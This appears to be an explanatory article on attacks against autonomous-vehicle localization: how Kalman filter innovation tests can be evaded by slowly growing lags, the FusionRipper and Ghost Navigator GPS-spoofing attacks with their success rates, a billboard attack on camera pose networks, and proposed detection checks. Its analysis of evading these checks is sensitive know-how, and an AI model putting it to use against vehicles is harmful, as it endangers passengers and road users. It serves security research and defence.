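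None of these four companies is known to rely on a single-image localization network. They publish few details of their software, and other companies may do things differently. But there is no public evidence that any car on the road today uses the kind of system the 2022 attack targets.

### How a filter treats a surprising measurement

A Kalman filter is the usual way to combine several sources. Shen, Won and colleagues surveyed 18 fusion papers from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used one.

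For a car on a straight street, the filter needs only two numbers: the estimated position and its variance $P$, which is the expected squared error. When the wheels report a step, the filter moves the estimate forward and adds $q^2$ to the variance, where $q$ is the expected error of one step. This gives a predicted position $x^-$. The camera then reports a position $z$ with variance $R$, and the filter moves part of the way towards it:

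$$\hat x = x^- + K\,(z-x^-), \qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

The gain $K$ is the weight the filter gives to the camera's measurement. It is close to 1 if the filter assigns the camera a much smaller variance than its own prediction, and close to 0 if it assigns the camera a much larger one. After the update, the variance of the estimate falls from $P$ to $(1-K)P$.

The difference $z-x^-$ is called the innovation. Before using a measurement, many filters test whether the innovation is too large to be ordinary noise, and reject the measurement if

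$$\frac{(z-x^-)^2}{P+R} > 3.841$$

The limit is the square of 1.96, so the filter rejects any measurement more than 1.96 standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, it also rejects one in 20 correct measurements. At ten images per second, that is one every two seconds, so a car can't treat every rejection as an attack.

### A jump and a slow lag

Suppose a car drives at 36 km/h and takes ten images per second, so it moves 1 m between images. The filter's gain has settled, and its position estimate is correct when the attack starts. One attack makes the camera-based position jump back by 17 m. The other makes it fall behind by another 10 cm with each image, which also adds up to 17 m after 170 m. The table shows what the filter does for different expected errors. These figures are illustrative and leave out random noise.

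| Expected error of one wheel step | Expected camera error | Jump of 17 m | Growing lag | Final lag of the filter's estimate (growing lag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 2 m | Rejected | Rejected from the 50th image | 1.0 m |
| 2 cm | 10 m | Accepted | Accepted | 2.6 m |
| 10 cm | 2 m | Rejected | Accepted | 15.0 m |
| 10 cm | 10 m | Accepted | Accepted | 8.9 m |

If the filter is set for a camera error of 2 m, its limit is about 4 m and it rejects the jump. If it is set for an error of 10 m, the limit is almost 20 m and the jump passes, but the camera then has so little weight that 20 images move the estimate by at most about 3 m.

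The growing lag does the most damage in the third row, where the filter weights the camera heavily and allows for a 10% wheel error at each step. The estimate follows the camera so closely that the innovation never gets large enough to fail the test. In the first row, the filter gives the wheels more weight, so the estimate stays near the true position as the camera's reading drifts away, and the filter eventually starts to reject the camera.

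A simple rule describes what happens if the lag keeps growing. If the camera falls behind by $g$ per image, the estimate eventually falls behind at the same rate, so the innovation settles at $g/K$. With a settled gain, each update also removes as much variance as the next step adds, so $KP=q^2$, which is the same as $K^2(P+R)=q^2$. Putting both into the test gives

$$\frac{(g/K)^2}{P+R}\le 3.841 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g\le 1.96\,q$$

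Whether a lag can grow indefinitely without failing the test depends only on the accuracy assumed in the filter for the wheel measurements, not on the expected camera error. The camera's weight determines how closely the estimate follows the camera and how long the filter takes to detect the lag.

Wheel measurements matter because a filter without them might calculate the car's speed from the camera-based position estimates. A steadily growing lag in those estimates would then look like the car moving slightly slower.

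The 2022 billboard shifted the estimate by up to 33 m over about 60 m of driving, or 55 cm per metre if the shift grew evenly. Suppose a filter had combined that network's estimates with wheel odometry, which it expected to be off by 10 cm per step. With an expected camera error of 30 m, roughly the network's mean error, the filter would have accepted every image, but its estimate would have fallen only about 3 m behind the car. With an expected camera error of 2 m, it would have rejected the camera's estimates from the ninth image on, when its own estimate was less than a metre behind. Either way, the car would probably have announced the turn in time. An attacker would need the lag to grow much more slowly, so the pattern would have to work from much further away.

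### Attacks that got past the filter

Shen, Won and colleagues tested how well Apollo's filter withstands GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits fake satellite signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. They found that sensor fusion protected the car most of the time. Even with the strongest attack they could find for each moment of a recorded drive, 71% of the attempts moved the position estimate by less than 50 cm. It takes about 90 cm to push a car off a local road and about 2.4 m to push it into the oncoming lane.

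But a few attempts moved the estimate by more than 2 m, and in those the error grew exponentially. The researchers call this the take-over effect. When the filter's position estimate is uncertain, the filter gives more weight to the satellite signal, and the false position pulls the estimate away from the true one. Once the estimate is far enough off, the lidar's correct position fails the innovation test, so the filter rejects it and keeps using the false satellite position.

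An attacker can't predict when the filter's position estimate will be uncertain, because this depends on sensor noise and small errors in the software. FusionRipper, the attack that Shen, Won and colleagues built, therefore works in two stages. The attacker first uses a vehicle following the car to add a small, constant sideways error to the car's satellite position, and watches whether the car drifts in its lane. If it does, the attacker increases the error exponentially.

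The attack was tested on six recorded drives, with the best settings for each drive and up to two minutes per attempt. At least 97% of attempts would have pushed the car off the road, and at least 91.3% would have pushed it into the oncoming lane. The attempts took less than 35 seconds on average. Shen later wrote that the group had informed 29 companies, of which 17 were investigating the problem and one had started on a fix.

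Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, found that the car's motion also affects how easily the attack succeeds. They generated noise-free sensor data, so that only the motion varied, and fed it into their own fusion filter. As the car accelerated, the filter gave more weight to satellite positions. At higher speeds, the sensors also determined the car's position less reliably. Their attack therefore waits until the car accelerates or cruises at high speed, instead of waiting for it to drift.

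The next table compares the two methods on a recorded drive, using Apollo's filter. Both tests included simulated errors in the spoofed signal.

| Attack | Off the road | Mean time | Into the oncoming lane | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 59.5% | 20.2 s | 45.5% | 24.5 s |
| Ghost Navigator | 82.0% | 16.6 s | 73.5% | 21.8 s |

FusionRipper did much worse here than in its original tests, probably because of these added errors and different settings. The comparison also somewhat favours the newer method, which started during acceleration or cruising, while FusionRipper started at random points. Zhang and colleagues then ran the attack on a small vehicle using Apollo's software at 1 to 4 m/s, and the vehicle hit the curb or other roadside obstacles. They inserted the false positions into the data because transmitting fake satellite signals is illegal.

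### What carries over to a camera attack

Both attacks push the car sideways by falsifying satellite signals, not camera images. But the weakness in the filter also applies to camera-based localization. A test that compares each measurement with the current estimate can't recognize a false source once the estimate has moved towards it. If a car gave a localization network enough weight, a billboard could in principle cause the same take-over.

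A billboard would be a much weaker tool than spoofing, however. A spoofer follows the car, watches how it reacts and can continue for minutes. A printed pattern can't adjust to the car's reactions, and the one in the 2022 simulation worked over only about 60 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 4.3 seconds. The two spoofing attacks took an average of 16 seconds or more to cause a sideways error of 0.9 to 2.4 m. The position estimate usually has to be many metres off to cause a late turn.

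Satellite positions may also be less able to correct the error near a turn. According to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator*, the filter gives them less weight when the car is slowing down or standing still. A car normally slows down before a turn, but if its position estimate lags, the turn appears farther ahead than it is, and the car may not slow down in time. No one has tested whether the weight given to camera positions also changes this way.

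Lidar also helps, because a printed pattern hardly changes the shape that the laser measures. But Zhang and colleagues point out that lidar works less well in bad weather and in places where everything has the same shape. Beside a long, smooth wall, for example, it can measure the distance to the wall but not how far the car has driven along it. The camera would matter most in such places, so an attacker might choose one.

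### Comparing lane markings with the map

*Drift with Devil* left open how to detect such an attack. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, proposed a check that uses the camera as a second opinion. From the fused position and the map, the software calculates how far the car should be from the centre of its lane, $D^{\text{map}}$. From the lane markings in the image, it measures how far the car really is, $D^{\text{lane}}$. It then adds up the differences:

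$$S_i=\max\big(0,\; S_{i-1}+|D_i^{\text{map}}-D_i^{\text{lane}}|-b\big)$$

Adding up the differences lets the check detect an error too small to stand out in any one image. The allowance $b$ offsets ordinary noise, so the total $S$ stays near zero on a normal drive. If $S$ exceeds a fixed limit, the car brakes and stops in its lane.

On 562 simulated attacks based on recorded drives, the lane-detection check caught every FusionRipper attack and raised no false alarms. In a test with a full-size vehicle at 4 m/s, the attack moved the car 2.59 m off centre without the check, but at most 0.36 m with it. But this test took lane positions from the map and the car's unaltered location rather than from a camera, so it tested the response to an attack more than the lane detection.

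The check would miss a lagging position on a straight street. A car that is 17 m ahead of its estimated position is still the same distance from the lane markings, so $D^{\text{map}}$ and $D^{\text{lane}}$ agree. On a bend, the check could detect the lag because the car would reach the curve before its estimated position does, but a street leading to a junction is often straight.

The software also turns off the check where the map shows no lane markings, as at many junctions. Shen and colleagues consider this acceptable because a spoofer can't choose where the attack will succeed. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal in a place without markings. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attack that uses a billboard, because the billboard's owner chooses its location.

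### Checks for a lag along the street

Wheel odometry measures distance along the street, which the lane check misses. A slow lag in the position estimate is too small for a wheel check to detect from one image to the next, but the software can also compare the wheel distance with the position estimate over the whole street. If the wheel measurement is accurate to 1%, it is off by 1.7 m after 170 m, and a lag of 17 m would be ten times that. The comparison needs a reliable starting point, which could be the previous turn, because the junction where the car turned is known.

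Shen, Luo and colleagues tested checks that predict a car's motion and found that they performed close to random guessing. But those checks calculated the motion from the car's control commands instead of measuring it, and they had to detect sideways errors of less than half a metre. Detecting a late turn should be much easier because the check can tolerate errors of several metres, though these studies did not test such a check.

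A wheel check can't find a lag that was there from the start, for instance because the car worked out its first position from a misleading image. Recognizing the junction could reveal such a lag. Waymo's maps include stop signs, curbs and crosswalks, and the company says its cameras can see traffic lights hundreds of metres away. If the car sees a stop line 10 m ahead and the map puts it 27 m ahead of the estimated position, the estimate lags by 17 m. Junctions are usually much further apart than that, so the nearest one is probably the right match even if another looks like it.

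Shen, Luo and colleagues suggest extending their own check to use stop lines and crosswalks, but note that it is unclear how common these markings are and how reliably software recognizes them. The car also has to act on what its camera detects, and the pavement robot described earlier tended to rely more on the stated distance to a turn than on its camera images. If the same camera is used for both localization and the check, an attacker could try to mislead both networks at once, though a single pattern would have to work against both.

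The backup systems that companies describe would probably not catch the error before the turn. Zoox independently checks the planned path for collisions, according to CleanTechnica, and Waymo has backup systems that can slow or stop the car. But driving straight on at a junction is usually safe, so a collision check is unlikely to flag it.

Deciding what the car should do after an alarm is also difficult. Stopping in the lane makes sense if the car may be about to leave the road. If the error would only delay a turn, stopping could cause more trouble than the error, and an attacker could set off the alarm just to stop traffic. Malone and colleagues' simulated detectors were useful because the robot had a safer way to drive. A car with lidar and wheel sensors could ignore the camera's position estimate until it agreed with the other sensors again.

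If every check fails and the car misses the turn, it can still plan a new route, as the pavement robot did in simulation. The passengers then lose only a few minutes, unless the lag persists.

### Testing the pose estimator in advance

Engineers can also look for weaknesses in a pose estimator before it goes into use. Theau and Ducoffe (2026) did this for aircraft landing, not cars, in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*. In their system, a network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. They searched for the combination of camera rotation and contrast that causes the largest position error, and counted any error above 1,000 m as a failure.

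Gradient attacks did no better than trying random values, and often did worse. The error rises and falls irregularly as the image rotates, so a search that only moves toward higher error gets stuck at a local maximum. A method that divides the whole range into sections and keeps splitting those that look most likely to contain large errors found much larger ones. After ten rounds, it had ruled out more than 80% of the range. Under the most extreme conditions, with rotations of up to 30° and large changes in contrast, almost none of the 100 test images stayed within the limit.

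Some of these failures may be less dangerous than they sound. Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 m when the network found too few corners to calculate a position. A real aircraft's navigation system would detect that it had no position, whereas a wrong position can look normal.

Their result suggests that when gradient attacks find no weakness in a localization network, the search may have missed one. But their method can't simply replace those attacks. It searched two values, while the 2022 billboard had 768, and the number of sections grows too quickly to cover that many. They also deliberately left out patches, because a patch doesn't resemble camera motion. The method might be more useful for testing the conditions around a given billboard, such as the car's distance and the light, where a few values describe most of what changes.
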